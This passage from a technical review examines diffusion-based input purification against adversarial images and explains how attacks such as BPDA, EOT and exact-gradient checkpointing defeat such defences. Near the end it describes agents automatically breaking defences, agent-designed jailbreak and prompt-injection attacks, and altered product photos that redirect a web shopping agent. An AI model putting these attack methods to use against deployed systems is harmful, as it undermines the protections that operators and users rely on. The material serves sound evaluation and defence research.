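This is a reason to keep t small. But the limit is lowest at t = 0, where the purifier does nothing, so the theorem does not show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

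In their CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise level t rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t was between 75 and 150, depending on the attack. The best result on the eyeglasses task used far more noise, with t = 500, where the usual schedule turns an image x into 0.28 · x + 0.96 · noise. Clean accuracy was still 93.8%. The right noise level therefore depends on how fine a distinction the classifier must make.

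### DiffPure's original results

| Data and classifier | Attack and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best competitor's robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 65.2% (adversarial training, no extra data) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 length 0.5 | 91.0% | 78.6% | 78.3% (adversarial training) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 37.9% (adversarial training) |
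| ImageNet, DeiT-S | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 73.6% | 43.2% | 35.5% (adversarial training) |
| CelebA-HQ faces, eyeglasses | BPDA+EOT, 16/255 | 93.8% | 90.6% | 75.0% (GAN purifier) |

Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 images per dataset. For AutoAttack, they averaged gradients over 20 random runs and computed them with the adjoint method, which saves memory but is approximate. Later tests with more accurate gradients lowered the reported robust accuracy from 70.6% to about 46%.

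DiffPure's lead was larger against attacks that its competitors had not trained on. A CIFAR-10 network trained on changes of up to 8/255 per pixel scored 49.0% against such changes, 19.2% against an ℓ2 attack of length 1, and 4.8% against StAdv, which bends the image slightly. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same attacks. Its scores are probably too high for the same reason as the 70.6%, but the first two are similar, which is consistent with a defence that never trained on any attack.

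### What later purifiers change

Guidance is meant to ease the trade-off in choosing t. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) explains that removing the attack takes a long diffusion, but a short one keeps the image similar, so some methods diffuse for longer and use the input image to guide the denoising. However, the input may be the attacked image. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested one such method, GDMP, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They used CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 20 steps of PGD and gradients averaged over 10 runs. Robust accuracy was 40.8% without guidance and 41.0% or 38.2% with it, depending on how GDMP measured similarity. Guidance raised clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

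Other purifiers use the classifier's own predictions as a guide. One of these, COUP, scored 50.8% in the same test, compared with 56.0% for DiffPure. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the attack has already fooled the classifier, the classifier's guidance pushes the image further into the wrong class.

NADD uses much more noise than DiffPure, roughly 50 times as much relative to the image on CIFAR-10. So little of the picture remains that the denoiser alone would produce a different one. NADD therefore combines the denoiser's direction at each step with a pull towards a target, which is the input plus a random offset. Nguyen and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit on the offset's length to keep the result close enough to the input to preserve its content, but not so close that it copies the attack. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops before the end.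 When it continued to the end, it restored the attack, and robust accuracy was close to zero.

NADD needs only 29 denoising steps. An ordinary diffusion model loses accuracy if the defender skips too many steps. When Liu and colleagues cut a CIFAR-10 purifier from 100 steps to 20, clean accuracy fell from 85.9% to 81.5% and robust accuracy from 47.3% to 45.2%. With 5 steps, clean accuracy was 49.5% and robust accuracy was 21.8%.

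Some defenders run the purifier more than once. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, proposed a version that adds noise to the image and removes it eight times. Others clean many copies of the same input and combine the classifier's outputs. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, averaged the outputs for 50 copies. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.0% to 93.3%, because the prediction no longer depended on a single random draw. Accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients, at 8/255, fell from 45.7% to 42.8%.

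Sun and colleagues' method, SSNI, adapts the noise level to each input. A second network estimates the score, a vector that points towards more probable images. The score tends to be longer for images that are further from ordinary ones, and in their measurements its length grew with the size of the attack. SSNI therefore adds more noise to images with a long score and less to clean ones. They report that this raised both clean and robust accuracy, even against an attacker who knew the defence. *MANI-Pure* (2025) instead varies the noise within an image, adding more to the frequencies where attacks do the most damage. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) builds on AudioPure, which applies DiffPure's two stages to sound.

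A defender can also train the denoiser on attacks. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on perturbations designed to fool a classifier after denoising and reshaped to resemble the Gaussian noise used in diffusion training. In their PGD test on CIFAR-10, this raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 56.0% to 62.1%, and the fine-tuned denoisers also helped classifiers that were not used in the training. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 46.9% to 48.0% at a perturbation size of 4/255. The method applies adversarial training to the purifier, so the defence is no longer independent of the attack, but the classifier is unchanged.

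*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the others. Small adversarial changes make the model focus on irrelevant patches, and the reconstruction gets much worse. AMRM-Pure therefore repeatedly adjusts the input, within a fixed limit, to lower the reconstruction error, which amounts to using PGD as a defence. The strongest version uses a diffusion-based model called MaskDiT, fine-tuned with the classifier's loss.

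### One purifier, three scores

A purifier's reported robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a budget of 8/255. PGD+EOT here uses 200 steps and averages gradients over 20 runs.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | PGD+EOT | AutoAttack | BPDA+EOT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 89.0% | 46.8% (retest) | 70.6% | 81.4% |
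| Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% | 82.3% (one round) |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% | 85.2% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned MaskDiT | 93.1% | 62.1% | 75.8% | 85.4% |

Purifiers have improved under all three attacks over four years, but their scores differ more between attacks than they rose in that time. The choice of attack can also change which defence scores higher. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained network of the same size scored 66.0% under PGD+EOT, higher than NADD, and 63.4% under AutoAttack, lower than NADD. Dou and colleagues note that several studies have found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Since measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, the lowest figure in each row is the one to use.

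The same caution applies to ImageNet. NADD's main result is 44.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255 with a ResNet-50, which Nguyen and colleagues call a record for both purification and adversarial training. The adversarially trained models they compare it with date from 2019 to 2021. AMRM-Pure reached 36.9% at the same budget, but under PGD+EOT and with a ResNet-101, so we can't tell from these two figures which purifier is better.

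### Why purification works

Nie and colleagues argue that noise washes out the attack and the denoiser then recovers the clean image. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals instead of recovering them. The average ℓ2 distance from the originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it, and a measure of visual similarity also got worse.

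The main rival explanation for the robustness of diffusion purifiers is their randomness. A purifier draws new random numbers for every image, so a change that an attacker computes against one set of draws will meet a different set when the image is submitted. A result in the DiffPure paper hints at this effect, since removing the randomness from the denoising stage cut robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.6% to 39.9%.

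Liu and colleagues tested the idea by giving the attacker the purifier's random draws. They compared a purifier that uses randomness in both stages with one that uses it only when adding noise. The first kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the noising draws, but lost most of it when the attacker knew all the draws. The second lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew the noising draws. If adding noise removed the attack, knowing the draws should not have mattered so much. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers mostly evade the best attack direction and are poor at removing perturbations.

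Liu and Wei found the same drop but gave purification more credit. With the random draws fixed and known to the attacker, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% under ordinary PGD to 23.7%. On ImageNet it fell from 63.7% to 29.5% under BPDA. Randomness therefore accounts for about two thirds of the 71.9% and half of the 63.7%. Averaging gradients only partly overcomes this randomness, since the direction found by PGD+EOT had a correlation of 0.17 with the best direction for a given set of draws.

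They trace the remaining robustness to compression. When the random draws are fixed, a purifier maps slightly different versions of an image to nearly the same point. In their tests, a cloud of such versions shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, which reduces the attacker's change to about a quarter of its size. The resulting image differs from the original, but the classifier usually labels it correctly. Across purifiers and noise levels, stronger compression went with higher robust accuracy. One purifier skipped the noising stage and scored 34.9% with fixed draws, compared with 23.7% for the full procedure. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that added noise removes the attack's effect.

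Liu and Wei's analysis suggests that the denoiser mainly shrinks differences that do not occur among natural images and preserves those that do. This supports only a weaker form of the projection account, in which the purifier moves an image towards natural images in general. An attack made of natural-looking changes should then pass through largely intact.

Whether the randomness really protects a system depends on the deployment. Few attackers will know the random draws in advance, and the fixed-draw test gives them more information than a white-box attacker usually has. But an attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new draw each time, and an image that fools the system on one draw in five has a better than even chance of succeeding within four attempts. Averaging over many cleaned copies makes retries nearly useless, and it lowered robust accuracy by only about three points in Du and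 colleagues' test.

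## Testing preprocessing against an attacker who knows about it

Most of the earlier scores for simple filters come from attackers who computed their changes on the classifier h alone and then submitted the result to the whole system, h(g(x)). Such a test measures how well an attack survives a step the attacker ignored. It gives little evidence about whether a different change within the same size limit would fool the system, and one usually would. Guo and colleagues reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet for their strongest transformations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the transformation and the classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0% at the same attack size.

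A fair test therefore treats h(g(x)) as a single function. PGD works unchanged as long as the attacker can get a gradient for the whole chain. This can be difficult because the preprocessor may have no useful derivative, may behave differently on every run, or may have too many steps to fit in memory.

### Approximating a missing gradient

Rounding to 3 bits changes pixel values of 130 and 131 both to 144, so a slight increase from 130 doesn't change the classifier's input. The derivative of the rounding step is zero everywhere except at the bin edges, where it does not exist. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is also zero, so PGD stays at its starting point.

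Athalye and colleagues' solution, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), relies on the fact that most preprocessors return something close to their input. If g(x) ≈ x, then the derivative of g is roughly 1. The attacker can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Run the current image x through the real preprocessor to get z = g(x).
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
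3. Use that gradient to update x, as if x and z were the same image.
4. Pull x back inside the budget and repeat.

In symbols, ∇ₓ L(h(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(h(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x).

With rounding, a pixel at 156 soon crosses into the next bin if the attack pushes it upwards. A pixel at 144 can't leave its bin within a budget of 8, so pushing it has no effect. Because step 1 uses the real preprocessor, each new gradient reflects which pixels have crossed. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation for the forward pass as well as the gradient was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

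The stand-in can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, another 2018 defence, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp when computing gradients.

BPDA stops working when g(x) is far from x. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that averaging, Gaussian blur and JPEG barely change clean images, while diffusion purifiers make strong structured changes to them. A diffusion purifier's score under BPDA is therefore almost no evidence of robustness. Du and colleagues measured 86.1% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under BPDA and 41.8% under the same kind of attack with exact gradients.

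### Averaging over random draws

If the preprocessor is random, a gradient computed on one run is partly specific to that run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over m independent draws r₁, …, r_m before each step:

gradient ≈ (1/m) · [ ∇ₓ L(h(g_r₁(x)), y) + … + ∇ₓ L(h(g_r_m(x)), y) ]

Averaging gradients over many random draws of the preprocessor tends to cancel the parts that differ between draws and leave the part that raises the loss under most of them. If the preprocessor is also non-differentiable, as image quilting is, the attacker uses BPDA to approximate each gradient in the average.

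To attack random resizing and padding, an attacker only has to sample the possible arrangements. Xie and colleagues, who proposed the defence, had considered an attack on all the arrangements and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 0.0% at 8/255, whereas the lowest figure Xie and colleagues had reached was 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs.

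The attacker has to average at every step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence whose designers had run PGD several times without averaging and then averaged the finished perturbations. This rarely produces a successful attack when the individual runs have failed.

### Exact gradients through a long purifier

A diffusion purifier runs a large network dozens or hundreds of times. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values from every run until the backward pass, so memory use grows with the number of runs. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on how accurate the solver is.

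Du and colleagues' framework, MEFA, uses gradient checkpointing instead, which trades time for memory:

1. Run the purifier forward and save only the image after each step and the random numbers that step used.
2. Go to the last step, load its saved input, and run that one step again with the same random numbers.
3. Compute the gradient for that step and multiply it into the running total by the chain rule.
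4. Discard the internal values and move to the step before.

The graphics card holds only one step in memory at a time, and the gradients are exact apart from rounding error, but computing time roughly doubles. In Du and colleagues' comparison on an energy-based purifier, which cleans an image in 1,500 small steps, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps. The attack is still slow. A hundred PGD steps against this purifier or DiffPure can take several days, which helps explain why earlier evaluators settled for approximations.

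### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for all these obstacles, which hide the direction an attack needs without removing the adversarial examples. They distinguish three kinds: shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because of operations like rounding; stochastic gradients, which depend on random draws; and vanishing or exploding gradients, which very long computations make too small or too large to use. A designer may cause any of these by accident.

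An evaluator can often spot the problem from results that should be impossible if the attack is working properly:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box or transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker could have used the same method.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. Such an attacker could simply replace the picture.
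- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Combined with adversarial training, it was 80% accurate under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% accurate under a transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues add another sign, an adaptive attack that does no better than one that ignores the defence.

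Researchers have since treated the five signs as a test that a defence can pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that some defences that inject noise into the network obfuscate gradients without showing the signs. The absence of warning signs is therefore only weak evidence that an evaluation is sound, although the presence of one is good evidence that it is flawed.

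### The defences of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that had no formal proof and were supposed to withstand a white-box attacker. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model in the paper that proposed the defence. The table shows four defences that change the input.

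| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues' strongest transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 budget | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |

Defense-GAN partly withstood attack. Athalye and colleagues searched the images its generator can produce and found adversarial examples among them. If Defense-GAN reconstructed images perfectly, it would return these examples unchanged and the classifier would mislabel them. Its reconstructions are imperfect, which happened to disrupt the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, reduced accuracy to 55% on handwritten digits.

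The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the figures its designers had claimed. Adding PixelDefend to it gave no extra robustness, and adding thermometer encoding lowered its accuracy to 30%. The thermometer-encoded network had trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand stronger ones.

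By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some kind of adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and, using only known tools, reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the reported figure. The designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

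ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, is the closest of the thirteen defences to Guo and colleagues' methods. Its designers had used BPDA but had not averaged over the random masks. BPDA alone left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and averaging over 40 masks at each step lowered this to 15%. The adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, whereas the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. When Tramèr and colleagues then removed the preprocessor, they could not get the classifier's accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining accuracy therefore seems to come from training on masked images rather than from masking them at prediction time.

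Mixup Inference blends each input with other images and averages the classifier's outputs. On an adversarially trained network, it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.5% to about 57%. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack, accuracy was 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points higher than without the preprocessor.

Sometimes the attack needed better settings. One of the thirteen defences, which combines several diverse networks, had 48% accuracy in the original test. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, and running 250 iterations cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack brought it to 0%. When judging a defence, it helps to ask whether the evaluators kept adding iterations until accuracy stopped falling.

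### Random transformations and models that learn to ignore them

Defenders responded to these attacks by adding more randomness, but Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that this approach undermines itself.

They first showed that most of the older defences were not random enough to require EOT. Against random resizing and padding, the published attack used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradient computations. Plain PGD with one draw per step succeeded every time within 200 steps. Each step uses a new draw, so a long attack with suitable step sizes averages over the draws anyway. EOT did help against heavy Gaussian noise. When both attacks used 1,000 gradient computations, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

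A defence with enough randomness to hinder an attacker also makes the classifier less accurate, so the defender has to train the classifier on transformed images. But if the classifier h learns to ignore the transformation g completely, h(g(x)) gives the same answer as h(x), and the attacker can ignore g too.

Gao and colleagues prove this for a small example. The correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the only input, x, follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1. The best classifier reports the sign of x. The attacker can move x by up to ε. Of the inputs that the classifier gets right, the share that it still gets right under attack is

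Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1)

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal number is less than a. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which both shifts and blurs the input. If the defender retrains the classifier to correct for the shift, the share becomes Φ((1 − ε)/s) / Φ(1/s), with s = √(1 + σ²). Their formulas give these results for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1:

| System | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
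| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, original classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained classifier, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The third column shows Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness, which the defence improves until the defender recovers the lost clean accuracy. The last column is the product of the previous two. It shows robust accuracy in the usual sense, which never rises above that of the undefended classifier. The apparent gain comes from excluding inputs that the defended system misclassifies even without an attack. Reporting only attack success rates on correctly classified images can hide this.

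The example has a single input, so the attacker always knows which direction to change it. With thousands of inputs, randomness can also conceal the best direction, and the proof does not cover that benefit. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that this benefit is small for transformations. They tested the Barrage of Random Transforms with up to six operations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 8/255. Training the classifier on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Gaussian noise also became a much weaker defence after the same kind of training, but it kept more of its effect than the transformations did.

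The large gains that Guo and colleagues reported from retraining do not contradict this, because their attacker was still using the old network.

### Diffusion purifiers under accurate gradients

DiffPure's reported robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has fallen as attacks have used better gradients. The figures below all use a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and about 500 test images, though *ADBM*'s sample may differ.

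| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD+EOT | Adjoint | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack | Shortened purifier | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD+EOT | Shortened purifier | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | PGD+EOT | Exact | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, one cleaned copy | PGD+EOT, adaptive step size | Exact | 45.7% |
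| Du and colleagues, 2026, 50 cleaned copies | PGD+EOT, adaptive step size | Exact | 42.8% |

Lee and Kim's results in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* let us separate the causes. They computed gradients through a shortened purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in few enough steps to fit in memory. With PGD+EOT as the attack, replacing the adjoint method with the shortened purifier lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. With the shortened purifier, replacing AutoAttack with PGD+EOT lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. AutoAttack became the standard for deterministic networks, and its documentation warns about randomised ones.

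Exact gradients then lowered the figure only slightly, from 45.7% to 42.8%, which is close to the sampling error for 510 images. *ADBM* (2024), which also used checkpointing, and Du and colleagues independently got nearly the same number, which suggests that better gradients would help PGD+EOT little more here. The drop from 70.64% to 42.75% over the whole period is far too large to be sampling error. It also reverses the original comparison with adversarial training, since the best adversarially trained competitor in Nie and colleagues' test scored 65.2%.

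Other purifiers lost even more. In Lee and Kim's tests, GDMP fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%, and DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to 0%. SODEF scored 49.3% under exact gradients, while the classifier it was meant to protect scored 53.7% without it. Du and colleagues tested an energy-based purifier whose designers had reported 54.9%. A smoother version, which allows more reliable gradients, scored 49.8% under BPDA but only 6.1% under exact gradients. On ImageNet at 4/255, they measured 22% on only 100 images for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, compared with the 40.9% originally reported.

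Random defences also make it hard to decide when an attack has succeeded. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported an accuracy of 46.9% for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran the same attack and cleaned each finished image 50 times, accuracy was 61.6%. Many of the images had apparently succeeded on one lucky draw but failed on most others. *DiffBreak*, by contrast, argues that testing only one purification per image makes a purifier look too safe, and that purification collapses once the evaluator allows for an attacker resubmitting the same image. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point.

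Each criticism is right about a different kind of system, so the evaluator should test the purifier as it is deployed. If the purifier cleans one copy of an image and the attacker can try again, the evaluator should count the image as broken when any of several attempts succeeds. If the system averages over 50 copies, the evaluator should score only the averaged answer.

Even 42.8% is an upper bound. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all draws can weaken an attack, because the gradients for different draws may conflict. They get better results by concentrating on the draws that are easiest to exploit. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) prove that a gradient attack on the full system acts mainly on the diffusion model rather than the classifier. The attack steers the purifier into producing adversarial output, which undermines the idea that a purifier always gives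 the classifier an ordinary image.

*TARO* (2026) also introduces an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which look more like natural variation and are hard for a denoiser to remove. It reports that this attack reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while its own purifier stayed substantially more robust. The attack limits how different the image looks to people instead of capping the change to each pixel, so the 0.0% is not directly comparable with the 42.8%. In practice, an attacker can use whichever kind of change works.

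### When the attacker does not know the defence

Defenders often reply that real attackers will not know about the filter, and this is sometimes true. An attacker may compute a perturbation on a public model and upload it once without studying the target's preprocessing. Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations make attacks harder for people who know little about the transformations and can send only a few queries. But Tramèr and colleagues regard tests against such attackers as a sanity check that belongs in an appendix, because defending against someone unaware of the defence is not hard.

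Athalye and colleagues accept threat models in which the attacker doesn't know the model's weights or the random draws, but they think the attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to send queries. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, since slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

Keeping the type of filter secret gives little protection, because only a handful of fast transformations are in common use, often with the settings from the first papers. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target uses JPEG, blur or rounding can treat the choice as another random variable and use EOT to average over all of them. Gao and colleagues note that attackers can also infer a preprocessor by querying the system and then work on a local copy, unless the defender keeps changing the range of transformations.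 A secret random seed or a private set of weights is easier to defend, because the defender can replace it after a leak.

Researchers who study attacks on AI agents now commonly assume that the attacker knows the defence. *PIPETTE* (2026), which tests defences against malicious instructions hidden in the text an agent reads, gives the attacker knowledge of the agent's architecture, input format and defence mechanism. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had almost completely stopped a fixed set of such attacks. Attacks that could adapt succeeded against four of the five.

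Grey-box results are still useful for ruling out filters, because a filter that fails against an unaware attacker will also fail against an informed one. They can also estimate the protection against people who use ready-made attacks without testing them on the target. The 87.8% that Belousov and colleagues measured for three-level dithering is a reasonable estimate of this protection for the attack and budget they used. It holds only while the attacker is unaware of the dithering, so it is not directly comparable to the white-box accuracy of an adversarially trained model.

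A defender who plans to rely on a filter should measure both figures. The difference between them is how much protection the system loses when an attacker learns about the filter. For many of the filters in this section, the loss is nearly all of the protection they provided.

### Automated attackers

For years, obscure defences had some protection because tailoring an attack to each one took work. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. Experts also had little reason to spend time on a single defence, since researchers generally do not consider breaking one enough for a paper. Published attacks therefore tend to cover eight to thirteen defences at once, and many defences never received a serious attack.

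*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents, given a paper and its code, could produce images that defeat the paper's defence. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research repositories and 24 that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Among single models, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, although the two did about equally well on the exercises. In an earlier version of the paper, the best agent broke 21% of the real ones.

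Published attacks on some of the defences could have been in the models' training data, but Carlini and colleagues found that even giving an agent the attack paper did not help much. They also warn that their copies of the defences may use poor settings, so a successful attack on a copy does not prove that the original is broken. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so 37% is probably well below what current agents can do.

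In newer work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes research agents that designed white-box attack algorithms. On tests of jailbreaking and prompt injection, these algorithms outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods they were compared with. They also worked on models and tasks that the agents had not used to develop them. Image filters are a different target, but attacking them also involves running code and trying to lower a measured value.

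Adaptive attacks that take little effort weaken the argument that nobody will bother to study a home-made filter. They are less of a threat to a system whose code and weights are private, because the agents in these tests had both. Defenders can use the same agents before deployment, and anyone can check the results by running the attacked images through the system and counting the errors. A failed attack is much less informative, because nearly two thirds of the real defences in the 2025 benchmark survived the agents, and many of them would probably not have survived an expert.

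## What preprocessing costs in time and accuracy

A defender usually can't tell which inputs an attacker has altered, so a preprocessor has to run on all of them. Every user waits longer, and some get wrong answers to ordinary inputs that the model would have got right without preprocessing. Most of the clean accuracies in the previous sections were measured on small photographs of a single object. The loss of clean accuracy can be many times larger on other inputs.

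### A purifier in front of a web agent

Lin and colleagues also used diffusion purifiers to preprocess the inputs to their shopping agent, which runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. With their AgenticPure test protocol, they measured how long purification took and how much accuracy the agent lost on clean inputs. In the web shop task, the agent saw a 960 × 540 pixel page with five product cards and a search box naming a product, and had to pick the right card. In the text-reading task, it answered questions from the TextVQA dataset, whose answers depend on text in photographs.

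The main attacker was grey-box. On shop pages, it altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose that product. On TextVQA, it altered the whole photograph by up to 8/255. Lin and colleagues prepared eight kinds of altered photo for each shop page and scored each defence on the one that worked best against it. Without a defence, the agent picked the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages. A second attacker knew which defence was in use and optimised the altered photo through that defence on the page being tested.

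Almost any filter looks robust if it degrades the image enough, so Lin and colleagues compared defences at similar losses of accuracy on clean inputs. Their main defence was Divide-and-Conquer, a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to the regions an attention map marks as important. It normally takes 200 denoising steps, but they also built a four-step version, which lowered accuracy on clean shop pages by 3.0 points. For each type of simple filter, they then chose the setting that lowered clean accuracy the most without exceeding 3.0 points, which for JPEG was quality 60.

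A draw in the table is one random run of the purifier. The agent's model processes every cleaned copy, and the system combines the results into one decision.

| Defence on shop pages | Seconds per draw | Draws per decision | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, attacker aware of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG, quality 60 | not reported | 1 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
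| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | 45.57 | 4 | 3.0 | 88.3% | not tested |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 1.05 | 4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same, page shrunk to 256 × 256 | 0.29 | 4 | 16.5 | 79.2% | not tested |
| SSNI | 12.35 | 10 | 2.5 | 56.7% | 30.0% (20 pages) |
| DiffCAP | 0.57 | 8 | 1.0 | 30.0% | 10.0% (20 pages) |

Cutting the purifier from 200 steps to four saved about 98% of the time with no measurable loss of accuracy. The four-step purifier also did far better than JPEG for the same loss of accuracy on clean inputs, whether or not the attacker knew about the defence. DiffCAP, which chooses its noise level from how the image's embedding changes, lost almost no accuracy on clean pages but protected the agent no better than simple filters did. SSNI did worse than a fixed noise level with the same loss of clean accuracy (56.7% against 75.0%), because its estimate of how much noise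 to add hardly changed when the attack was smooth and low in frequency.

The 57.5% is an upper bound, and some results suggest that a better attack would lower it. On ten pages, the four-step purifier's accuracy stayed between 70% and 75% as the budget grew from 8/255 to 24/255, and it was still 30% at 128/255, when the attacker could shift every value by half the brightness range. On 20 pages, giving the attack more iterations and a restart lowered this purifier's accuracy by only 2.5 points, but lowered that of a simpler purifier with a single fixed noise level by 15 points. Adding more noise outside the important regions raised accuracy under the informed attack to 80.8% and reduced clean accuracy by 5.3 points. That looks like a good trade, though Lin and colleagues did not report the same checks for this version.

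### Small text and shrunken images

A diffusion model has a fixed input size, here 256 × 256 pixels, and existing purifiers resize every input to fit. On a shop page, this shrinks a product photo from 176 × 176 pixels to about 47 × 83. Small writing suffers even more, and resizing lowered clean accuracy on TextVQA by 35.7 points. Lin and colleagues avoided resizing by cutting each image into overlapping 256 × 256 tiles, cleaning them separately and blending them back together. At this native resolution, clean accuracy fell by 4.0 points. A shop page needs about 15 tiles, which helps explain why a draw takes 1.05 seconds instead of 0.29.

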